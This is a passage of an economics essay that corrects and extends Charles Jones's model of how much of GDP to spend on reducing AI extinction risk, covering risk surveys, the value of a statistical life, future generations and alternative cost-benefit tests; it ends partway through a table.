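Jones's January 2025 draft has the same units, footnote and results, so the problem is older than the March version. He did not correct it in his later slides, and in the abstract of his published chapter he still recommends spending at least 1% of GDP a year. Lashkari and Chevalier, two economists who wrote discussions of the paper, did not raise the point either. Lashkari wrote the baseline as 0.16 × $86,000, which is one year's payment, without asking how many times people make it. Chevalier questioned whether the value of a statistical life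 applies to extinction at all, but wrote that the paper's core conclusion "seems incontrovertible".

### What survives the correction

Counting the cost every year has the same effect on the baseline as dividing the risk by ten. The published shares are therefore correct for risks ten times as large as those Jones used. The corrected model gives the following results with his other parameters unchanged.

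| Baseline risk | Optimal share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 2.6% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 12.0% |

Spending now starts at a baseline risk of about 2.4%, rather than 0.24% as in the published model. The share of GDP then climbs as steeply as before, so the model implies spending nothing at a 2% risk and $2.6 trillion a year at 5%. Many AI researchers surveyed put the risk at 5% or higher. At those estimates the model still supports very large sums, but it no longer supports the argument that a 1% risk is enough to justify spending.

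With the risk at 1%, optimal spending is zero, and changing one other assumption at a time rarely raises it. The value of a statistical life would have to exceed about $24 million to justify any spending. Even if spending could remove all of the risk instead of half, the first dollar would buy only 85 cents' worth of safety.

Higher effectiveness has a larger effect on optimal spending. Spending becomes worthwhile once a year's GDP would eliminate about 81% of the removable risk, and the optimal share reaches 1% of GDP at about 87%. It peaks at just over 2% when effectiveness is near 99%. In the published model, raising effectiveness above about one half lowered the optimal share. In this version, the agent spends nothing at Jones's assumed effectiveness, so spending at a 1% risk is justified only if safety work is much more productive than Jones assumed.

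The simulations change as much as the single cases. Integrating roughly over Jones's ranges gives the approximate figures below.

| Simulation | Runs with any spending, published | Runs with any spending, corrected (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 67% | 15% |
| One future generation counts | 85% | 45% |
| Baseline risk up to 10% | 87% | 50% |

In the main case, spending at least 1% of GDP is optimal in about 12% of runs, compared with 65% in the paper. The claim that spending 1% is justified in most scenarios therefore fails for someone who cares only about people alive today and thinks the risk is at most 2%. The odds that any spending is justified are roughly even if the risk could be as high as 10%, or if that person also cares about one future generation.

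In the main case, the best single budget for a government that doesn't know the true parameters is about 11% of GDP under the published accounting. It falls to zero when the cost is counted every year, because the first dollar then buys only about 49 cents' worth of safety, averaged over all of Jones's ranges. The first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety if one future generation counts, and about $2.40 worth with risks of up to 10%, so some spending is still right in either case, even for a government that is unsure of everything else.

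The correction also applies to the smaller sum of $100 billion a year that Jones considers easy to justify. Under his baseline assumptions, each year's $100 billion lowers everyone's chance of dying by only about 1 in 100,000, a third of the reduction needed to make it worthwhile. But those assumptions leave out cheap and effective early measures. If the first $100 billion went to the most promising safety work and achieved three times as much per dollar as the baseline implies, it would be worth spending even at a 1% risk.

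## How large the risk is and how much of it money can remove

If the cost is counted every year, no spending is justified unless the baseline risk (δ0), the removable share (φ) or the effectiveness of spending (ξ) is well above Jones's guess. There is a lot of evidence on δ0, though most of it is opinion, and much less on φ and ξ.

### Survey estimates of the risk

Jones relies on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, lists three versions of the main question on existential risk. One asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another covers only cases in which humans cannot control AI, and the third covers only the next 100 years. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random. The median answer was 10%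 for the version about losing control and 5% for the other two. These answers are rough guesses, since losing control is just one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and its probability should be no higher than the total.

Estimates of the risk also vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2% for the first version. The mean is arguably better for setting a budget, because the value of mitigation is proportional to the risk. For example, someone who thinks 0% and 10% are equally likely to be right should plan for 5%.

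Jones uses 1%, which he calls conservative. This is far below the survey's figure, but the survey covers a much longer period. A 5% risk spread evenly over 100 years is only about 0.5% per decade. In the corrected model, spending is justified only if the risk reaches 2.4%, so about half of the century's risk would have to fall in the ten years during which people pay. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could well believe this.

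The survey's 5% also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% is extinction, and that there is some evidence the fraction is low. The value of a statistical life doesn't cover disempowerment, so only the deaths belong in Jones's calculation. On the other hand, δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, and most respondents presumably assumed that some safety work would continue, in which case their answers understate δ0.

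### Newer forecasts

A 2026 survey is closer to the input the model requires because it specifies a time period and a death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the probability a panel of AI experts gave in May and June that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
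|---|---|---|---|
| AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Interpolating between the dates gives a risk of catastrophe over the next ten years of about 2.2% in the rapid scenario and 0.4% in the slow one. The 2.2% figure is just under the corrected model's break-even point of 2.4%. But if the catastrophe killed exactly 10% of people, each person would have a 10% chance of dying in it, so each person's risk of dying could be as low as 0.2% in the rapid scenario.

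Other estimates of the risk range from almost 0 to almost 100%. The updated version of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the mean forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The heads of several AI companies have mentioned 10 to 25%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

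Field finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety are also the least concerned, and suggests that ignorance explains some of their optimism. The larger survey gives this little support, since respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also had a median of 5%, and those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Interest in the subject can still greatly affect the estimates when people choose whether to take part. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was about 50%.

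*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the survey question. Because the models learned from human writing, including writing about this survey, their answer is weak evidence about the risk.

### Criticisms of the surveys

Lashkari, in his discussion of Jones's paper, lists several biases that could distort the researchers' answers to the survey. People tend to overstate small probabilities, judge vivid scenarios more likely than dull ones, and be overconfident, and their answers depend on how the question is framed. He also quotes Weiss-Blatt, a writer and researcher, who calls the survey part of "a well-funded panic campaign" by people already worried about extinction. Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, whom he also quotes, objects that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer"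 perspective and that a careful risk analysis would be more useful. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly focuses on such risks.

AI Impacts has good evidence that worried researchers did not skew its survey sample. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and only about 10% of respondents described the social impact of advanced AI as a particular interest. The median risk estimate stays at 5% even after excluding everyone who had thought about the subject at least moderately. The response rate was 15%, so some bias could remain, but it would have to come from something other than interest in the topic.

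People's difficulty with estimating small probabilities is a harder problem to dismiss. AI Impacts cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answer as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and that nobody seems to have repeated the result. Both replies are reasonable, but if even a small part of that effect applies to AI researchers, the risk is far below the level at which Jones's model supports any spending.

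### Planning for the worst plausible probability

Because the estimates disagree so much, it is unclear whether a planner should average them. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, even if they have no reason to think either colour is more likely. In Lashkari's version, the planner assumes the worst plausible probability of catastrophe and chooses the spending that does best under that assumption.

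Suppose the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. In the corrected model, a planner who considers all these values equally likely would budget for the average, 5%, and spend 8.3% of GDP a year. An ambiguity-averse planner would budget only for the highest risk they consider plausible, so they would spend 15.8% if that risk is 10% and about 39% if it is Yampolskiy's 99%.

Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour more spending, because the planner is also unsure how well mitigation works, and in the worst plausible case it doesn't work at all. Jones's ranges for φ and ξ both start at zero, so a planner who assumes the worst about everything would expect a high risk that money cannot reduce, and would spend nothing. If they could rule out any effectiveness below 0.2, with half the risk removable, they would spend 7.2% of GDP at a 10% risk. This planner would benefit more from evidence that safety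 work has some effect than from a better estimate of the risk.

### Jones's assumptions about effectiveness in dollars

Jones's range for ξ, from 0 to 0.99, corresponds to a much narrower range of dollar amounts than it suggests. The table uses US GDP of $31 trillion, a 1% baseline risk and a removable share of one half.

| ξ | Cost of halving the removable risk | Fall in risk from the first $100 billion | Cost per American life saved |
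|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $204 trillion | 0.2 in 100,000 | $173 million |
| 0.2 | $96 trillion | 0.4 in 100,000 | $82 million |
| 0.5 | $31 trillion | 1.1 in 100,000 | $26 million |
| 0.8 | $13 trillion | 2.6 in 100,000 | $11 million |
| 0.99 | $4.7 trillion | 7.4 in 100,000 | $4 million |

Even at the most optimistic end of Jones's simulations, halving the removable risk costs $4.7 trillion, and $100 billion removes only 1.5% of it. For a $50 billion programme to halve the removable risk, ξ would have to be so close to 1 that a calculator would round it to 1. The simulations include many cases in which safety work is useless, but none in which it is that cheap.

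The share of the risk that spending can remove, φ, is even harder to estimate because it depends on what counts as mitigation. If mitigation means only AI safety research, some of the risk may remain however much people spend. If it also includes paying companies not to build the most dangerous systems, unlimited spending could remove nearly all of the risk, and φ would be close to 1.

### The shape of the curve

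On Jones's exponential curve, each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, so returns diminish slowly. Suppose instead that they diminish faster, so that spending $1 billion a year has little effect and each tenfold increase from there removes another tenth of the removable risk. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion would then achieve as much as going from $10 billion to $100 billion. With a 1% risk, half of it removable, and lives valued at $10 million, the best budget over ten years is about $74 billion a year, or 0.25% of GDP. Halving the risk would halve the best budget. This curve has no threshold at which optimal spending jumps from zero to hundreds of billions.

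The first dollars could also be the least productive. A system for checking that every country obeys an AI treaty might be useless until it is nearly complete. If a programme costing $100 billion a year for ten years removed half of the removable risk, and anything smaller removed none, it would cost $1 trillion and be worth $8.5 trillion. Jones's test for zero spending depends only on the effect of the first dollar, so using it would mean wrongly rejecting this programme.

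### An expert estimate of what mitigation could achieve

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, provide some evidence on how much of the risk people could remove. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, and the experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 kinds of AI risk, first if governments and companies took no additional measures and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

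The efforts lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, and from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, from about 17% to 9%. These cuts of nearly half are close to Jones's removable share of 0.5, but his figure is the most that unlimited spending could achieve, whereas the experts were considering affordable measures. If such measures cost 1% of GDP a year for five years and reduced extinction risk by 45%, spending a full year's GDP would remove more than 99.99% of the removable risk, which is outside Jones's range.

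There are good reasons not to put such a number into the model. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction, and measures that prevent the smaller disaster may do little against the larger one. The experts also weren't told how much would be spent. Saeri and colleagues avoided stating the effort as a percentage of GDP because they thought even experts would not know what such a number meant in practice. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, and that the largest risks may have fallen most because they started highest.

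### Could the money be wasted or do harm?

A large budget may achieve little because few people are able to do the work. At $1 million per researcher, including equipment and computing, $100 billion a year would pay for 100,000 researchers. If the field cannot grow that quickly, much of the extra money will go into higher salaries for those already in it. This is a strong argument against spending $100 billion next year, but a weaker one against reaching that level later in the decade, since universities can train a researcher in a few years. Money can also buy things that don't require AI researchers. For example, vaccine factories and disease surveillance draw on existing industries and would help against an engineered virus, one of Jones's two dangers.

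Safety work can also make AI more capable. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which brings in revenue and may speed up the race to build the next model. Funders can avoid some of this effect by choosing work with little commercial value, such as protecting models from theft or testing whether they can help build weapons. But safety work is often hard to distinguish from commercial work, and companies that receive safety money have a reason to blur the distinction.

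A large new budget could also easily fund harmful projects along with helpful ones, since people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making things worse. Jones's model leaves out this possibility because ξ cannot be negative. If a programme has a one-in-four chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it, its expected benefit is half what it would be if it were certain to help. That would be a reason to start small and stop funding projects that fail, rather than to spend nothing. Jones's planner cannot do this because they choose a single spending share for the whole period. Lashkari suggests a model in which the planner decides repeatedly and learns about the danger along the way.

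### Mitigation that slows AI down

Jones takes the pace of AI development as given. Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from that pace, because most of the mitigation measures that a prominent group of AI scientists proposed in 2024 would also affect how AI develops. For example, a rule that a company must prove a model safe before training a larger one costs the government little, and its main drawback is that it delays whatever good the larger model would have done.

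The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed something similar for automated AI research. If this research became too dangerous, policy would push companies to move resources from it into safety research or wider use of existing AI. Hardly any of this would appear as safety spending, but if AI were about to raise national income by 3%, a one-year delay would cost about 3% of a year's GDP. A share of GDP that counts only safety spending therefore understates what society gives up, and may also understate how much of the risk society can remove.

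### A model that spends compute instead of dollars

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) measures safety research in compute, the processing power that AI companies run on, rather than in money, which avoids the problem of pricing it. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one AI company over the 18 months in which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At first the company devotes 50% of its compute to making its models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. A regulator can move compute into safety research but must limit how much service customers lose.

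Danger accumulates both with the time spent at each level of capability and with each step to a higher one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. The probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the total danger accumulated over the 18 months. If the company changes nothing, P is 75%, which corresponds to an H of 1.39.

The main case allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Using this allowance at a constant rate raises safety research to 14.8% of compute and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 58%. Doing more of the research early lowers it to 51%. In that plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5% by the time the company is halfway to its final level of capability. Early research is better because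 the knowledge it produces protects against all later risks, and because there is less compute at the start, so customers give up less.

The same plan lowers a 25% risk to 14% and a 5% risk to 2.6%. These are the same result at different starting risks, since the plan cuts H by about half each time. Further spending has less effect. Tripling the budget lowers the 75% risk to 36%, and doubling that larger budget lowers it only to 30%.

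The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which is also a judgment based on the group's scenario. He further assumes that doubling the compute for safety speeds up learning by about a fifth, and that the danger ends after the 18 months. The model shows what follows if safety research is productive, but none of these numbers measures how well it works, which is still in doubt.

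In the main case, the compute for safety work comes from serving customers, who get slower or scarcer AI services, and new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. Gan's model has no prices, so it does not show who would bear the financial cost. The compute could instead come from capability research, which would delay better models but give safety work more time. Taking it from customers sacrifices less if the company can give them most of its research compute once the 18 months are over. If it can't, or if research already takes more than about 64% of compute, slowing capability research sacrifices less. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that basis, Gan concludes that the compute for additional safety work should come from capability research.

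A rough conversion to dollars shows how far Gan's assumptions are from Jones's. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If that doubled every six months, as compute does in Gan's model, moving ten percentage points of it to safety would cost about $11 billion over 18 months. In Gan's scenario, a constant shift of that size cuts H by 38%. In Jones's baseline, cutting a 1% risk by 38% would take about two years of US GDP, or $64 trillion. Including ten such companies would raise Gan's figure to $110 billion, still hundreds of times less than Jones's.

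## What a life is worth and whose lives count

When Jones's model subtracts the cost of mitigation for every year, the first dollar spent buys only 42 cents' worth of safety in his baseline. That amount rises in proportion to the value of life, so it would reach a dollar if a life were worth about 2.4 times his figure. His figure could well be too low, because he counts only people alive today and assumes they will go on living much as they do now.

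### From $10 million to 180 years of consumption

Jones values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at about 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000), so each of their forty remaining years is worth about 4.5 years of consumption. A year of life can be worth more than everything a person consumes in it because the VSL is measured in the last dollars people spend, which matter least to them. With θ at 2, someone who loses a tenth of their consumption for a year loses only about 2.5% of the wellbeing that year gives them.

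Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working paper behind his 2024 thought experiment, valued a year of life at six years of consumption. Both papers value that year at $250,000, but the earlier one divides it by annual consumption of $40,000. The U.S. Department of Transportation, which raises its VSL with prices and incomes, set it at $13.2 million for 2023. At that value, a life is worth 236 years of consumption, or 5.9 for each remaining year. Jones's published baseline share would be 18.8% instead of 15.8%, and in the corrected model the first dollar would buy 56 cents' worth of safety.

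Jones runs his simulations with a VSL as low as $5 million, for readers who think the usual estimates are too high, and as high as $15 million, to allow for some benefits of AI such as longer lives. The published share is 8.3% at the lower value and 20.2% at the higher one, but in the corrected model the best share is zero at both. Even at $30.2 million, the highest estimate the EPA uses, the best share in the corrected model is 2.7%.

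Jones lowers the 180 to 122 because the catastrophe comes ten years from now, when a 40-year-old has fewer years left to lose and those years count for less. This leaves out children born during those ten years, whom the catastrophe would also kill. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, calculate that people alive in 2025 would account for about 80% of the American life-years at stake in a 2035 catastrophe, and children under ten for most of the rest. Including them raises the value of preventing the catastrophe by a quarter. This doesn't depend on any particular view about future generations, because these children will exist whether or not anyone spends money on AI safety. Including them and using the Department of Transportation's VSL brings the value of the first dollar to 70 cents.

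### Richer lives and longer lives

If AI goes well, the survivors may be much richer than people are now. How much this adds to the value of surviving depends on θ. With θ = 2, a year of life after the danger is worth 5.5 − 1/c years of today's consumption, where c is future consumption as a multiple of today's. The table shows the same calculation for other values of θ, each starting from Jones's 4.5.

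| Consumption after the danger | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Twice as high | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Ten times as high | 8.8 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| A hundred times as high | 22.5 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The first dollar of mitigation would break even only if a year of later life were worth 10.6. With θ = 2, it cannot be worth that much, however rich people become. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), people would have to become more than 450 times as rich, and with θ = 0.5, about 17 times as rich.

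Lashkari points to evidence for a low θ. In the standard model, a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by roughly (θ + 1/6)%. The studies he cites put this increase between 0.5% and 1%, which implies a θ of about 0.3 to 0.8. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) uses 1%, so its VSL doubles when incomes double. With θ = 2, the VSL would more than quadruple. Jones considers only θ values of 1 or more, which he regards as the most relevant and macroeconomists commonly use. If Lashkari is right, Jones's model undervalues a rich future, though the future would have to be very rich for this to change the answer.

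Longer lives have a larger effect, because the value of extra years is not capped in the way the value of extra consumption is. Jones describes such gains as "in the same units" as existential risk. If new medicines gave today's 40-year-olds 71 years after the danger instead of 30, the first dollar would break even at any θ, provided every year counts equally. If later years are discounted at 1%, they would need about 95 years.

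### The Covid-19 estimate behind the method

Jones's way of valuing lives comes from Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*. They asked what fraction of one year's consumption Americans would give up to avoid all the deaths from the pandemic. As a first approximation, the answer is the mortality rate, times the value of a year of life, times the number of years each victim loses:

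0.44% × 6 × 14.5 = 38%

This treats every dollar given up as equally painful. With θ = 2, the exact answer is 0.38/(1 + 0.38), or 28%. Jones later called this 28% of GDP, but the original paper measures it as a share of consumption. Since consumption is about two thirds of GDP, that would be about 18% of GDP.

The mortality rate has the largest effect on the result. With a rate of 0.81%, based on an early Imperial College London study, people would give up 41% of a year's consumption. Valuing a year of life at five years of consumption instead of six lowers the 28% estimate to 24%, and valuing it at seven raises it to 31%.

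The victims' ages matter too. Covid mostly killed older people, who had fewer years left. If it had killed the same share of people but taken forty years from each, the 28% figure would have been 51%. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be closer to that case. Hall and colleagues estimate a total of $6.1 trillion at the higher mortality rate. They contrast this with a $65 trillion estimate by the economist Luigi Zingales, who assumed more than twice as many deaths and fifty lost years for each.

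Their calculation avoids the units problem in Jones's 2025 model because the risk and the payment both last one year. It does not estimate how much safety the money would buy.

### From tiny risks to large ones

Most evidence on the VSL comes from yearly risks of around 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk spread over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 10% risk is about 1 in 100. Multiplying risks this large by $10 million ignores that each additional dollar people give up is a greater sacrifice than the last.

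For a 1% risk, the error is small. If people paid every year for ten years to remove the whole risk, simple multiplication implies they would give up 12.2% of their consumption. The figure falls to 10.9% after adjusting for the fact that each further cut hurts more than the last. For a 10% risk, multiplication gives 122%, which nobody could pay, and the adjusted figure is 55%. Jones's model already makes this adjustment, so the objection applies more to his $100,000 example than to his estimates of the optimal share.

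However, this adjustment comes from the assumed utility function, not from observing people who face large risks. Almost no ordinary job carries a 1-in-100 chance of death per year, so we cannot use wages to test whether people would behave as the formula predicts. The extrapolation is short enough to be reasonable for risks of around 1%, but at 10% the result depends as much on the choice of θ as on the evidence from wages.

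### Is extinction worse than the sum of all deaths?

Chevalier objects that Jones prices the end of humanity as the sum of the costs of losing each individual life. Neither Covid nor the usual uses of the VSL, such as road safety, could lead to extinction. She thinks society's willingness to pay to prevent extinction may differ from this sum, and cites the small budget for asteroid defence as a sign that it could be lower. She acknowledges that the budget may also be small because the public finds very low probabilities hard to judge.

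The sum is correct by construction for Jones's representative agent, who cares only about their own life and loses the same amount whether they die alone or with everyone else. Real people also care about others, which could make the sum too high or too low. A parent may refuse a dangerous job because of what their death would do to their children, whereas extinction would leave nobody to grieve or to lose a breadwinner. But extinction would also kill the children, and a parent would usually pay a great deal to prevent that.

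Extinction may be worse than the sum of the individual deaths, mainly because nobody would be left to recover. If a disaster killed 90% of humanity, the survivors could have children and eventually rebuild. Extinction would prevent every later life and end every project that people expect others to continue, such as scientific research, a family or a language. On this view, the last 10% of deaths would do far more damage than any earlier 10%.

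Survey answers about how bad extinction would be depend heavily on what people have in mind. In an experiment by Schubert and colleagues that Shulman and Thornley describe, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

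Some philosophers reject the idea that preventing future lives is a loss. They argue that an event can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist cannot miss anything. On this view, extinction would be terrible because of the people it killed, but no worse than the sum of their deaths. Others give priority to preventing suffering, and for them a future with enough suffering could even count in favour of extinction. Chevalier cites the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö to show that not all philosophers agree that extinction is bad.

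This disagreement matters for the corrected model, in which the deaths of people now alive are not enough on their own to justify spending at a 1% risk. It doesn't undermine Jones's main case, which assumes only that those deaths are bad.

### Giving weight to future generations

When Jones adds one future generation, he values each newborn's life at twice a 40-year-old's remaining life, since a newborn has about twice as many years ahead. He regards this as conservative because future people may be richer and live longer. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission similarly doubled the adult VSL for children, in guidance it later withdrew. In a comment cited in the Federal Register (2026), the economist Kip Viscusi told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach.

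The calculation behind Jones's published 29.5% gives one future generation more than twice the weight of everyone now alive, which is enough to raise the corrected share from zero to 4.9%.

Jones does not derive the number of future generations he counts, but his discount rate suggests a number. If the population stays constant and people live for 80 years, births each year equal one eightieth of the population. Adding up all future births, with each year's births counting 1% less than the year before, gives 1.25 times the current population. Counting one future generation, as Jones does, is therefore close to counting everyone who will ever be born, at the same discount rate he applies to the present generation. The table repeats this calculation for other discount rates on future births and leaves the value of present lives unchanged.

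| Yearly discount rate on future births | Future populations counted | Corrected optimal share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.63 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 1.25 | 6.7% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 13.0% |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 28.8% |

Lowering the discount rate by two percentage points can thus raise the right budget from nothing to $2 trillion a year. As the rate approaches zero, the share of GDP to spend rises towards 100%. Shulman and Thornley consider this a serious defect of arguments that rest on the enormous number of possible future people. Such arguments support more spending on safety, but they also support extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and no democratic government could keep imposing those sacrifices on its voters.

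Shulman and Thornley suggest basing the weight on future people on what citizens themselves would pay. Economists often leave altruism out of cost-benefit analysis because if you value your neighbour's safety out of concern for their wellbeing, you should also mind the taxes they pay for it, and the two effects cancel out. Future people will not pay for today's safety programmes, so concern for their wellbeing does not cancel out in this way. If each American would give $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, for example on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization. This is far less than Jones's extra generation implies, though Shulman and Thornley hope that public debate would increase it.

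### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. By that estimate, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

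They propose a ten-year programme that they expect to cost less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go to vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. They assume that the programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they test it as a US agency would:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
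2. In a population of 330 million, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate that US agencies use, reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. If only Americans alive today count, the benefit is still $517 billion. Under the assumptions the authors consider more realistic (a 0.5-point reduction in risk, an $11.8 million VSL and a 3% discount rate), it is $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

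The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which has not been measured. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the available evidence and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This assumption makes the programme about twelve times as effective per dollar at saving American lives as AI spending is in Jones's baseline, which is why the same kind of test gives opposite results.

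Their argument also supports much less spending on AI than the total suggests. They expect AI safety and governance to cost up to $10 billion over the decade, or $1 billion a year, about a three-hundredth of Jones's 1% of GDP. That spending passes their strictest test if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. To pass the same test, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would have to lower the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, nearly half of the AI risk they assume for the decade. With their more realistic VSL and discount rate, about 0.2 points would be enough.

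The pandemic measures are also better supported by evidence than AI spending is. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures cost. Pandemics of that size have occurred about once a century, but nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from past ones.

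### Could the same money save more lives elsewhere?

By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the programme costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. Charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for several thousand dollars. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible could therefore object that the $400 billion should go to global health instead.

The comparison is less lopsided if foreign lives count on both sides. If spending $400 billion lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, the cost per life is $16,000. Malaria nets still look cheaper per life saved, though the cost would rise far above its current level if a donor spent $400 billion on them. The objection is much stronger in Jones's baseline, where AI safety costs about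 $26 million per American life saved, or roughly $1 million per life saved worldwide.

The usual reply is that governments apply the VSL to their own citizens. A US agency deciding on a road barrier asks whether the Americans who pay for it value their added safety more than the money, not whether the money would save more people in Malawi. By that standard, Shulman and Thornley's programme compares well with many transport and environmental rules. The reply works for a government spending its citizens' taxes on their own protection, but it gives a private donor no reason to prefer AI safety to malaria nets. Counting only Americans also excludes most of the benefit, since about 96% of the people an AI catastrophe would kill are not American.

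Domestic health care is a more relevant alternative use of the money. American researchers often judge treatments by whether they cost less than $50,000 per year of healthy life gained. Shulman and Thornley consider this threshold outdated and argue that inflation and growth alone would bring it above $100,000. At $100,000, their programme's benefit is $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

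## What people would pay to remove the risk entirely

The optimal share of GDP depends on how much spending reduces the risk, and the evidence on that is poor. Some economists avoid this problem by asking for the largest risk of extinction people would accept in return for faster growth, or the most consumption they would give up to eliminate the risk. Both answers depend heavily on whether utility has an upper limit.

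### The risk worth taking for 10% growth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) builds two models of the decision to develop AI. In the simpler one, people choose how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Both the growth and the danger end when they switch the AI off.

Using AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% in every later year but carries a 1% chance of losing all those years. This is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life today at six years of consumption. That value rises as people get richer, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, and θ determines how quickly it reaches ten.

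With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), the value rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, at a cumulative extinction risk of 33%. With θ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the cumulative risk is 4%. With θ = 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, when the cumulative risk is 2%.

The 33% figure is sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, running the AI is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so people should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

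In Jones's other model, people face a single risk when they adopt the AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year forever instead of 2%. He also considers a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and an AI that halves death rates as well as raising growth. In his working paper, Jones gives the largest risk that a social planner should accept in each case.

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
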